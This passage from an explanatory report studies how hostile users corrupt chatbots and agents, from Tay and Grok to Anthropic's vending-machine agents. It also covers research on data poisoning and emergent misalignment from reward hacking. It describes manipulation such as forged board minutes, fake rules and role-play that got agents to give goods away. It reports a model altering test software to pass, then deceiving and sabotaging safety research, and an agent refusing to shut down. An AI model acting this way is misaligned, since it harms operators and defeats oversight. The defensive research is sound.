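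Better evidence would be a troll's claim reappearing later in Tay's conversation with someone else. The closest example comes from Ethics Unwrapped, which describes a troll who tweeted that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tay soon tweeted the same claim without the "probably". Tay may have learned the claim, but it may also have been replying directly to the troll or repeating a dictated tweet. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study from the security catalogue MITRE ATLAS, states that Tay repeated abuse unprompted to innocent users, and BuzzFeed News reported that Tay had absorbed hate speech. Such learning is plausible because Microsoft designed Tay to learn, but the public examples do not establish that it happened.

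Outsiders would need Tay's code or its full logs to settle the question, and they have had neither. On its website, Microsoft mentioned only "relevant public data" that it had cleaned and filtered. Thomas suspected that the command was a leftover rule from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot, and flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* gives the same explanation. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI.

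### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen it

Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) observed that the press focused more on the people who had talked to Tay than on its designers. Miller and colleagues put the responsibility on the designers. Their argument concerns "learning software", which they define as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. When ordinary software fails, someone can usually trace the failure to a line of code, because the code is fixed at release. The developers of learning software cannot know what it will become after release. They may not be able to predict a particular attack, but they can expect the software to do something they did not foresee, so Miller and colleagues conclude that ignorance of its future behaviour is no excuse. They had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011.

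They call for a controlled environment for early learning, outside review like that for experiments on human subjects, openness about what developers do not know, and more testing than other software gets. Their most practical suggestion is that staff should have read Tay's tweets before they were published, at least on the first day. The trolls would then have had no audience and no way of telling whether their attack was working. This was affordable, because reading 96,000 tweets at five seconds each takes about 133 hours, so nine people could have kept up over 16 hours, though Tay would have answered more slowly.

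The argument is sound as a general warning, but Tay may be a poor example of it. If the main fault was a forgotten command, Microsoft failed at ordinary software testing, and a chatbot that learned nothing would have been just as exposed. Thomas quotes a better example, though only an anecdote, from a programmer whose chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The programmer traced the remarks through the logs to a single abusive user. He or she left the chatbot running, and after some months of other conversations the remarks had become rarer but had not stopped.

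### Teaching abuse through conversation

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of learning under controlled conditions. In *dialogue-based learning*, developers periodically retrain a chatbot on its recent conversations. They train it only on the users' messages, because a chatbot that imitated its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. Each user message becomes an example of how to respond to the few messages before it. If the retailer's assistant asks whether the kettle arrived safely and the customer answers with an insult, training treats the insult as a good answer to a friendly question.

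The attacker in these experiments was a program posing as one or more users. It could not tamper with the training process or the chatbot's side of the conversation. The researchers attacked two small chatbots, one they had built from a language model called BART and the other a compact version of Facebook's BlenderBot. Facebook had trained BlenderBot on conversations selected for qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the honest users. After one round of retraining, the researchers counted the toxic replies, meaning those harmful to a user. The table shows the results when the attacker used a chatbot trained to write abuse that fitted the conversation.

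| Conversations containing the attacker's abuse | BART, replies to clean messages | BART, replies to toxic messages | BlenderBot, replies to clean messages | BlenderBot, replies to toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

If an attack poisoned 1% of conversations, polite users would hardly notice, but abusive users would quite often get abuse back. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, says that poisoning 1% of the training data is enough to make a chatbot toxic. In these experiments, that was true mainly of the chatbot's replies to people who were already abusive. This still matters on a public site such as Twitter, because trolls can provoke the chatbot in front of everyone else.

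The attacker could also plant a backdoor by sending a harmless message containing a trigger word and following it with abuse. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 75% of messages containing the trigger and to 1.3% of other clean messages. BlenderBot resisted varied abuse, with a rate of only 2% even when the attacker had poisoned 30% of conversations. The rate rose to over 99% when the abuse was more repetitive, though repetition also makes an attack easier to spot.

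### Which filters held

Weeks and colleagues tried three defences, all of which rely on a classifier that recognises toxic text. The first removes toxic messages before training. The second also screens the trained chatbot's replies, choosing from 20 candidates. The third keeps the toxic messages but labels them, so the chatbot learns the difference and developers can ask it for clean replies. Against the 30% attack on the BART chatbot, the defences cut the share of toxic messages that received toxic replies from 60.5% to between 5% and 7%.

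The researchers then let the attacker adapt, using a program that replaced words in the abuse with synonyms until a different, publicly available classifier no longer recognised it. The rate was now 37% with the filter before training, 34% with labels and 18% with the double filter, compared with 57% with no defence. Only the double filter kept toxic replies to clean messages below 2%. Even these results overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers had trained the classifier on abuse much like the attacker's. A classifier trained only on insults caught 70% of the abuse aimed at the BART chatbot, compared with 97% for the original.

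Optimus is meant to work even with a poor toxicity classifier. It replaces each flagged reply with a polite synthetic one, retrains the chatbot on the result, and then uses direct preference optimisation to make the polite version more likely than the toxic one. In one test on a Llama 2 chatbot, poisoned data raised toxic replies from 13.1% to 59.6%. With Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, replacement alone reduced the rate to 16.9%, and the full method reduced it to 7.7%. Perspective had missed about 80% of one category of abuse in that data, so the effect of preference tuning seems to extend to examples the classifier never flagged. Cheruvu and colleagues found that deleting the flagged messages never restored a chatbot to the level of one trained on clean data.

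All these defences assess only the text, not who wrote it. Weeks and colleagues deliberately did not study how to detect malicious accounts, but this is an obvious approach to try, since someone who sends one abusive message is likely to send more.

### Judging a message or judging its sender

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, users supply messages and mark each one as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from those labels. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by paid workers, and about 10% of the messages in the pool were unsafe. In half the pool, the workers had tried to fool a classifier, for example by writing abuse without swear words.

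The users were simulated. "Helpers" always labelled messages correctly. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and "master trolls" did the same with the deceptive messages. "Lazy trolls" often labelled at random, while "safe" and "unsafe" trolls gave every message the same label. "Gaslight trolls" sent only disguised abuse and labelled all of it safe.

Every filter in the study starts with the same cross-check. It divides the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the rest. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious. Per-message filters remove suspicious messages or flip their labels. A variant called soft bootstrapping keeps every message but trains on a blend of the user's label and the prediction. Per-user filters discard everything from anyone whose labels are suspicious too often. The combined method discards all messages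 from the worst users, then the suspicious messages from everyone else.

The table gives the classifier's error on 1,000 correctly labelled messages when half the users were trolls. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so random guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Trolls | No filter | Removing messages | Removing users | Combined | Mixed score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
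| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error from 4% to 31%, and the combined method brought it down to 12%. Perfectly removing the trolls' data would have brought it to 8%, which is still above 4% because less data was left to learn from. Removing whole users did worse than removing messages because it also discarded the fifth of ordinary trolls' messages that were labeled correctly.

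Each experiment used only 200 training messages from about 20 users, roughly ten per user. Ju and colleagues kept the data small to make an otherwise easy task difficult. On a large service, throwing away a troll's few honest labels would do much less harm, and the ranking of the methods might change.

### A score for each message

The "mixed score" in the table softens the choice between judging a message and judging its sender. For a message x, it is

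score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g,

where f(x) is the probability that the cross-checking model gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the same user's other messages. The filter removes messages that score below a threshold. The weight α decides how much the message itself counts. With α at 1, the user's record plays no part. (Ju and colleagues write at one point that this happens with α at 0, which contradicts their formula.)

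Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and two users mark the same message unsafe. The model gives this label a probability of 0.3, so f is 0.3 for both users. The first user's other labels average 0.9, so this user's label scores 0.60 and is kept. The second user's other labels average 0.2, so that label scores 0.25 and is removed. A filter that scored only the message would have removed both labels, because 0.3 is below the threshold.

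A patient troll can exploit the formula by labeling nine messages honestly, for an average of 0.9, and then adding a false label with an f of 0.2, to still score 0.55. A troll can also avoid building up a bad record by opening a new account for every message, since a new account has no record to average.

### Disguised abuse marked as safe

Against gaslight trolls, soft bootstrapping left the error at 21%, the same as with no filter, and every other filter raised it to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. If helpers send 100 messages, 10 of them abusive, and trolls send 100 abusive messages, only 10 of the 110 abusive messages have the right label. A model trained on this mixture may treat the trolls' labels as normal and the helpers' warnings as suspicious. The message filter caught just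 12% of these trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were false alarms.

This does not explain the worst result in the table. Removing whole users caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages with no false alarms, yet the error rose to 38%. Each experiment had so few messages that this result is hard to interpret.

The failure matters because learning from dialogue puts every troll in a similar position. Nobody labels the messages in an ordinary conversation, so training treats them all as acceptable unless a filter removes them. Ju and colleagues make this point about their second dataset, which came from real users of BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot Meta released in 2022.

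Paid workers judged 31% of those users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. For the test, three workers each judged 527 messages from 81 conversations. The researchers then looked for the bad messages with a safety classifier already trained on other data, so BlenderBot's trolls could not have corrupted it. They found bad messages more accurately when they took the user's other messages into account than when they judged each message alone.

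That is encouraging, but the study tested only detection. Ju and colleagues did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations, and they compared just two methods. The workers were asked "Is the last message a good response?", so a dull or off-topic message would also get a "no". The users were all in the United States, and trolls may behave differently elsewhere. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan without problems like Tay's.

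### Mistaking honest disagreement for trolling

A filter that flags disagreement will also flag honest people who disagree. Suppose 10% of the retailer's customers speak a dialect that the assistant imitates as a joke. They find this insulting and mark it unsafe, but most customers do not, so the model gives their label a probability of 0.1. These jokes make up 30% of the messages they rate. On the rest they agree with everyone else, at 0.9, so their record averages about 0.66. With α and the threshold at 0.5 again, the filter keeps their other labels, which score 0.78, but discards their complaints about the jokes, which score 0.38 and which only they could have contributed.

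Their record also counts against them. A customer from the majority who accidentally marked one such joke unsafe would have a record of 0.9 and score 0.50, just enough to pass. Somebody who objects every time therefore looks less trustworthy than somebody who objects once by accident. If the next model learns from the filtered data, it will assign the complaint an even lower probability. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of learning and leave open whether errors would compound or correct themselves.

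SafetyMix cannot measure this harm, because each message in it has one correct label and helpers always give that label. It does show that false alarms are common. When the combined method faced ordinary trolls, it should have kept 46% of the messages it removed. With no trolls present, most of the filters slightly raised the error, though the mixed score and soft bootstrapping did not.

Newer methods address part of the problem. Cheruvu and colleagues warn that deleting wrongly flagged messages can make a chatbot less useful, which is one reason Optimus replaces flagged messages with synthetic replies. This keeps the topic in the training data, but when an honest person's message is replaced, the dissenting view is still lost. Commercial systems that learn between versions, such as Intercom's, give staff time to review what a filter has removed, although outsiders seldom find out whether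 anyone does.

Miller and colleagues suggest an appeals process for Candid, a social network whose software scored posts and held back the offensive ones. Candid could explain why a post was rejected and let the user contest the decision, and the developers could use the borderline cases to guide what the software learned next. Ju and colleagues mention letting committed users settle disputes, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. Either would cost more than a formula. The retailer might keep the cost down by reviewing only complaints that several customers share. Shared complaints could still be dishonest, since Tay's trolls also acted together, but an employee who read them could probably tell a dislike of mocked accents from a prank organised on 4chan.

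## Hostile users and systems that do not learn from them

Trolls can make a system misbehave even if it never learns from them, because its replies depend on the text it reads, and users write much of that text.

### How users get around the rules

The retailer's assistant reads its system prompt, the conversation and any attached documents as one sequence of text. Markers show which parts came from the company and which from the customer, but no separate mechanism enforces the company's instructions. The model has only learned in training to give them more weight. Suppose the system prompt allows returns for 30 days, and a customer writes that head office has just extended this to 90. The assistant is supposed to act on much of what customers write, such as a request to answer in French, so it can't ignore everything they write and has to judge whether this claim is credible.

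Training an assistant to please people makes that judgement worse. An assistant that tends to agree with people may refuse the first request for a discount and grant the fifth. It also faces situations its training did not cover. Developers work hard to teach chatbots to refuse requests for weapons, but a request for a cheaper kettle looks harmless, and whether it is depends on the shop's margins.

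Hostile users also search for the rare inputs on which a system fails. Suppose a trick works on 1% of attempts. If a customer stumbles on it once, the trick will probably not work. But if 70 people each make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 97%, and whoever succeeds can tell the others. Good results in ordinary conversations are therefore poor evidence of how a system will cope with people who want it to fail.

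### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies in public when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in a 1990s video game.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company updated the published system prompt over the 4 July weekend. The new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The other change was accidental. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of obsolete instructions. These told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of causing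 offence, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

xAI said it had traced the behaviour to these lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It concluded that the lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values in some cases. They also made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. Grok's own replies appear in the same threads, so one hateful reply could presumably encourage the next.

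Some of the provocation came from trolls. Czopek describes an account under the name Cindy Steinberg that called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". Grok responded with an antisemitic remark about the surname. A user then asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok approvingly described measures from the Holocaust.

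The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, when xAI disabled Grok's replies on X. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). This explains only part of what happened. The users' questions were leading, but those quoted above did not tell Grok to praise Hitler, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting. According to PC Gamer, Musk later also blamed a "system prompt regression", meaning a change that broke something that had worked before.

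The published line about political incorrectness may also have contributed, though it is not among the three lines that xAI blamed. The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* (2025) reports that xAI added the line shortly before the antisemitic posts began and has since removed it. The timing fits xAI's account better, because the posts that praised Hitler came within a day of the accidental update, but the two changes could have reinforced each other. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told the Financial Times, which first published the article, that companies can avoid such errors through regression testing, which checks for unexpected effects whenever the code changes. The tests would have needed to include hostile threads as well as polite questions, because the obsolete lines did the most harm when Grok had something hateful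 to imitate.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, compared the episode with Microsoft's Tay but noted that the technology is different. xAI's account also implies a simpler repair than a chatbot that had learned from trolls would need, because the model had not picked up behavior that had to be trained out. The company removed the obsolete code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt.

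### An insider's change in May 2025

Two months earlier, Grok had misbehaved without any hostile users. On 14 May 2025 it brought up the debunked claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, Medicaid and the new pope. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

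*Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in Talking Points Memo, argues that people with access to Grok's prompt used it to produce propaganda. The writers did not know the prompt's exact wording, but other researchers had obtained similar answers by placing comparable instructions before ordinary questions. Those results show that a changed prompt is enough to cause such behaviour, but not who changed Grok's or why. In an earlier case, in February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help.

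Making Grok more resistant to its users would not have prevented the May replies, because Grok also gave them to people who asked about baseball. xAI instead promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. The July fault still occurred, though xAI describes it as a side effect of a code update rather than a deliberate edit to the prompt.

Blaming users can hide a company's own fault. Grok later began to praise Musk absurdly, ranking him above professional athletes and Jesus Christ. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. He may have been right, but his first remark in July had also blamed Grok's compliance with users and left out the faulty instructions. Anyone who can run the system can check such an explanation by asking neutral questions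 and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

A chatbot on a social network can only write posts, whereas an agent can also give away money. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the refrigerator.

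Anthropic reports that in the first phase, employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, and its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

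Yet Claudius was not simply obedient, since it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its training had probably prepared it for dangerous requests but not for colleagues asking for discounts. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Some of its mistakes did not result from customer pressure. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

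The same weakness appears in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at AI and technology companies, where people usually tried to trick the agents several times a day. One agent offered a customer $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent at first misunderstood and offered $1,000 of credit, but when the customer told it to do the sum correctly, it agreed to $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent estimated that the promotion had committed it to about $493,000 of goods for $40 of revenue. It cancelled these orders after a customer questioned its finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance, so it never incurred most of the loss.

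### What fixed the shop and what did not

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. By the end, the shop rarely lost money in any week.

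Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The employees had also tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager.

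An independent reviewer would have helped more. Suppose a trick fools an agent one time in ten. If a reviewer makes mistakes equally often but independently of the agent, the trick gets past both one time in a hundred. If the reviewer fails in exactly the same cases as the agent, the trick still gets past both one time in ten.

The newer agents remained gullible about facts and authority. Since 1958, US law has banned contracts that fix the price of onions months ahead, but the agents were ready to sign one until an employee told them about the ban. In a vote on a name for the manager, someone convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one proposal. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in.

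### The newsroom version

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test both versions over three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote an account that To Vima republished. The first version followed its rules while only a few colleagues were talking to it, but followed them less reliably after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all. Another journalist cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

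The second version, with Cash as manager, rejected price cuts and special requests for a while. Long then produced a document that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on to Cash, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

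Long changed Cash's belief about who was entitled to decide, so she did not need to persuade it that free snacks were good business. Cash could check the documents only by reading them and consulting Claudius. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had also grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers the public, so the episode may overstate how easily customers could mislead a commercial product.

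### Agents under pressure in 2026

Later agents resisted some of the same methods. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. When one editor used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and presenting a request as official, Vendo rejected that too.

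Vendo coped less well with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. A hostile group could exploit this without deceiving the agent, by sending more requests than it can handle.

The evidence that customers manipulated Luna, the AI agent running Andon's San Francisco shop, is mixed. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna gave a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a promised YouTube video, but refused a similar offer from an NBC News reporter who wanted a candle. The sweatshirt may have been a reasonable exchange for publicity, so this need not be manipulation. Poor finances don't prove manipulation either. According to Daily Sabah, Andon's café in Stockholm had less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000 within weeks of opening, but much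 of the money went on one-time setup costs.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's chief executive, told Fortune that he doubted people could now run the original vending machine much better than AI. He has an interest in good results, though, and an agent that rejected one forged letter might still accept a better one. In February 2026, a British shop's chatbot reportedly invented a discount and raised it to 80% after an hour of persistence, which shows that this tactic could still work on a small company's system.

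### When one message affects later conversations

A hostile message can keep affecting an agent after the conversation ends, even if the model's weights never change, because many agents save notes. Claudius needed notes from the start because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

Suppose the retailer's assistant keeps shared notes on company policy, and a reseller claims in a complaint that the firm waives the return deadline for trade customers. If the assistant saves this as a fact, it will read the note whenever the subject comes up. If that happens in 2% of its 5,000 weekly conversations, the false rule reaches 100 customers a week. The retailer can stop this by deleting the note, which is far easier than retraining a model on clean data, but it must also find any other notes the assistant based on the first one.

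The harm is smaller if each customer's notes are separate, because a liar then mostly corrupts their own record. Shared documents, such as a product review, a team's spreadsheet or a web page, are riskier because they can affect every agent that reads them, including those of companies the attacker has never dealt with. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI bots were steering shoppers to online shops that scammers had created with AI. In such cases, the user is honest and someone else supplies the hostile text.

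Andon Labs describes a mild example of lasting influence. A customer asked the agent that sold the $50,000 of credit to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message. The agent kept scoring each customer, and Andon Labs observed that it seemed far more focused on these scores than on profit. Anthropic employees similarly got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. The requests may have been kept in the agents' notes or only in a long conversation history, but either way one person's message changed how the agent treated other people.

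Agents can also write false notes on their own. While confused in the spring of 2025, Claudius recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened, and Vendo noted purchases it had not made. The retailer should therefore record who supplied each note, store customers' claims as claims rather than facts, and check them against its own records. It could also let notes expire after a month. This would remove old false notes, but a deaf customer who had asked the shop never to telephone would have to repeat the request every month.

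### Ranking instructions by their source

One defence is to train a model to follow its developer first, then the company that deploys it, then the user, and to treat documents as information rather than orders. Under this ranking, a file from a customer could not suspend Cash's powers, however official it looked.

Because the model has to learn the ranking, it can fail to apply it to an unfamiliar trick. The ranking also doesn't protect against false facts. A customer who falsely says the kettle arrived broken is giving information, not an order, and the assistant's own instructions tell it to refund broken kettles. The ranking also doesn't help when the highest-ranked instructions are at fault. In July 2025, xAI itself instructed Grok to match the tone of users' posts, and a more obedient Grok might have followed that instruction even more closely.

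A distrustful assistant may disregard true claims from honest users. If an employee promised a customer a late return over the telephone, an assistant that distrusts every such claim will turn that customer away as well as those who are lying. Vendo's rejection of a forged letter would be more impressive if it had also accepted a genuine one, but Lichtenberg describes no such test. Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. This refusal was correct if the journalist had no authority over Vendo, but it is alarming if Vendo would have refused its operators too. The retailer can reduce wrongful refusals by giving staff a separate way to confirm a promise, such as a note in the order database that customers cannot edit.

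### Limiting what an agent can do

Fixed limits in ordinary software do not depend on the agent's judgement. Cash had announced that no price should fall below a 50% margin, but this was only text, which later text could override. The forged minutes would have had no effect on a checkout program that blocked any price below cost, because they would not have been an input to it.

A limit restricts only the actions it covers. The newsroom agent had a balance of $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Twelve purchases at that limit would have used $960, so a per-purchase limit needs to be paired with a limit on total spending. Neither limit would have stopped Claudius from setting the price of existing stock to zero. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either somebody approved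 the purchase or the limit failed.

Honest customers lose some flexibility. A shop that cannot sell below cost cannot clear old stock or give a free kettle as an apology, and a customer with an unusually large claim must wait for a person. Filters on what a chatbot may write can also restrict honest users. After the July episode, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but a former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that eliminating such speech completely can mean sacrificing part of the user experience. A strict filter might stop a chatbot from answering a history student's question about Nazi propaganda.

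### Asking a person to approve costly actions

Requiring human approval lets an agent propose an unusual action without carrying it out. At one of Andon's machines, a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked for new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licences, but a human reviewer stopped it. In Project Vend, Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person to buy anything.

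Reviewing everything that AI agents write takes a lot of work. In 2025, Andon Labs could still read almost every customer conversation, but not all of the agents' reasoning and internal messages, so it used other language models to look for misconduct. Those models checked short stretches of text and often could not determine whether an agent's statement was true.

The retailer can estimate which refunds deserve a person's attention. Let p be the share of proposed refunds that are wrong, c the share of those that a reviewer catches, L the size of the refund, and k the cost of a review, including the customer's wait. Review is worthwhile when

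p · c · L > k.

If 1% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those and a review costs £6, only refunds above £750 are worth checking. If a trick spreads and 5% are wrong, the threshold falls to £150. For every 100 refunds that staff then review, they stop four bad payments and keep 95 honest customers waiting. Attackers who learn a fixed threshold can also stay below it by splitting a large claim into several small ones, so the retailer would have to add up each customer's refunds before comparing the total with the threshold.

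Project Vend gives some idea of how such caution affects customers. When Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, its prices tended to be higher and the waits longer. The shop could not have kept some of the cheaper, faster offers Claudius would otherwise have made, but customers who had never tried to trick Claudius paid the higher prices too.

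## From narrow cheating to general misbehaviour

If the retailer's coding agent learns to edit tests, the retailer can lock the test files. That solves the problem only if the agent has learned no other bad behaviour. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026), they trained GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant always answered with insecure code, without being asked for it or warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. The same insecure code had no such effect when the requests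 gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. The misalignment therefore seems to come from what the code implies about the assistant's intentions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in OpenAI models trained on wrong advice about health, law, money and other subjects. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

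### Why bad acts might strengthen a bad character

The leading explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, including villains, and that further training on bad acts makes it more likely to act as a character who would commit them. Suppose a coding agent can act like an honest programmer or like a cheat, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the honest one. The cheat would edit a test half the time, and the honest programmer 1% of the time. Each example of an edited test multiplies the odds of the cheat by 0.5/0.01, or 50, so after two examples the cheat has a probability of about 71%. If the cheat also tends to lie and steal, those acts become more likely too, even though no example contained them. Real training adjusts weights gradually instead of applying this formula, and the experiments used thousands of examples, but training would still shift the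 model towards the cheat.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. They picked the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had grown most after training on bad advice, then raised or lowered each one. The most influential one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it improved the badly trained models.

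This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the component. Still, the misbehaviour involves more than a single evil character. Several other influential components concerned sarcasm, and the misbehaviour varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

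Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward contains no malicious text to imitate, so the model was probably drawing on something it had already learned. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its private reasoning.

### Anthropic's experiment with real training tasks

Models learn to cheat on tests during ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas developers do not normally train them on deliberately bad advice. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examined whether cheating in the company's own training environments would lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the method and repeats it with open models.

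Anthropic's researchers first made sure the model knew some ways to cheat. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described these. In the other, the model trained on fictitious documents about them, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. The model then trained on coding tasks in which three cheats earned the reward. A program could exit with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or alter the testing software so that it reported every failure as a pass.

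As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing code. Rogero reports drastic increases in deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. The fictitious documents alone had not raised the misalignment score, which suggests that the harm came from practising the cheats rather than reading about them.

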